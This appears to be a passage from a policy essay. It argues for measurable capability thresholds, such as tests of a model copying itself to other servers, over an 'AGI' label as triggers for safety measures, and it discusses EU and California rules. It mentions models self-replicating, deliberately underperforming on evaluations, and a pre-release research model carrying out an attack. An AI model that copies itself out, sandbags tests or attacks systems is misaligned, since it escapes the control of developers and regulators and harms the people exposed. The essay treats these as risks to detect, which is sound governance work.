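A useful threshold must be measurable before a model is released, and it must prompt people to act in time. An AGI threshold is hard to measure because there is no accepted test for AGI, as the dispute over GPT-6 Astra showed. A company required to stop at AGI could always choose a definition that its model did not meet.

A rule that applies only to AGI also seems likely to take effect too late. Qwen3.6-27B can already copy itself to a poorly defended server, and hardly anyone would call it AGI. If only an AGI could outlast determined opponents, such copying may be a nuisance rather than a loss of control. But the rule would still give governments no measurable warning before a loss of control happens.

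Capability thresholds are more practical than the *AGI* label. A laboratory can count how often a model breaks into a machine and sets up a working copy of itself, and an outside group can repeat the test. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) argues that defining an unacceptable level of risk forces people to decide how much risk they will accept, and that tiers give definite points at which to take stronger precautions. The *AGI* label does neither, because two people can agree that a model is not AGI and still disagree about whether it is safe to release.

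Measurement is still difficult. Tests show only what a model did with particular software, which is why Astra had two very different scores on ARC-AGI-3. The EU Code therefore asks companies to test models with the tools that users and attackers are likely to have, and to guard against models that deliberately underperform. It suggests allowing at least 20 working days for most such evaluations.

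Whether a capability threshold triggers safeguards in time depends on where people set it. Suppose Anthropic had given each model Palisade's test before release, and had promised stronger safeguards once a model succeeded in half of its runs. Opus 4.5, at 16% in November 2025, would have been well below the threshold, and Opus 4.6, at 81% three months later, would have been well above it, with no warning stage in between. Opus 4.5 would have crossed a 10% threshold, leaving the company about three months to prepare for Opus 4.6. The Code's safety margin is meant to give companies this time to prepare, though a lower threshold also means more false alarms.

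Testing before release may not be early enough either. A research model that OpenAI was still testing and had not released carried out most of the July attack. The Code calls for lighter tests at set points during development, and SB 53 requires companies to explain how they review the risks before using a model extensively inside the company. Either measure could catch a dangerous model earlier, but only if someone tests the model before giving it tools and network access.

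California's law requires an annual review of its definitions so that developers can find out early and simply whether the law covers them, and outsiders can verify the answer. A count of the computing operations used in training suits those aims much better than a test of whether a model can evade its monitors, partly because a developer can estimate the count before training begins. But it would miss a small model that could spread, so it works better for deciding which companies must run tests than which models people can control.
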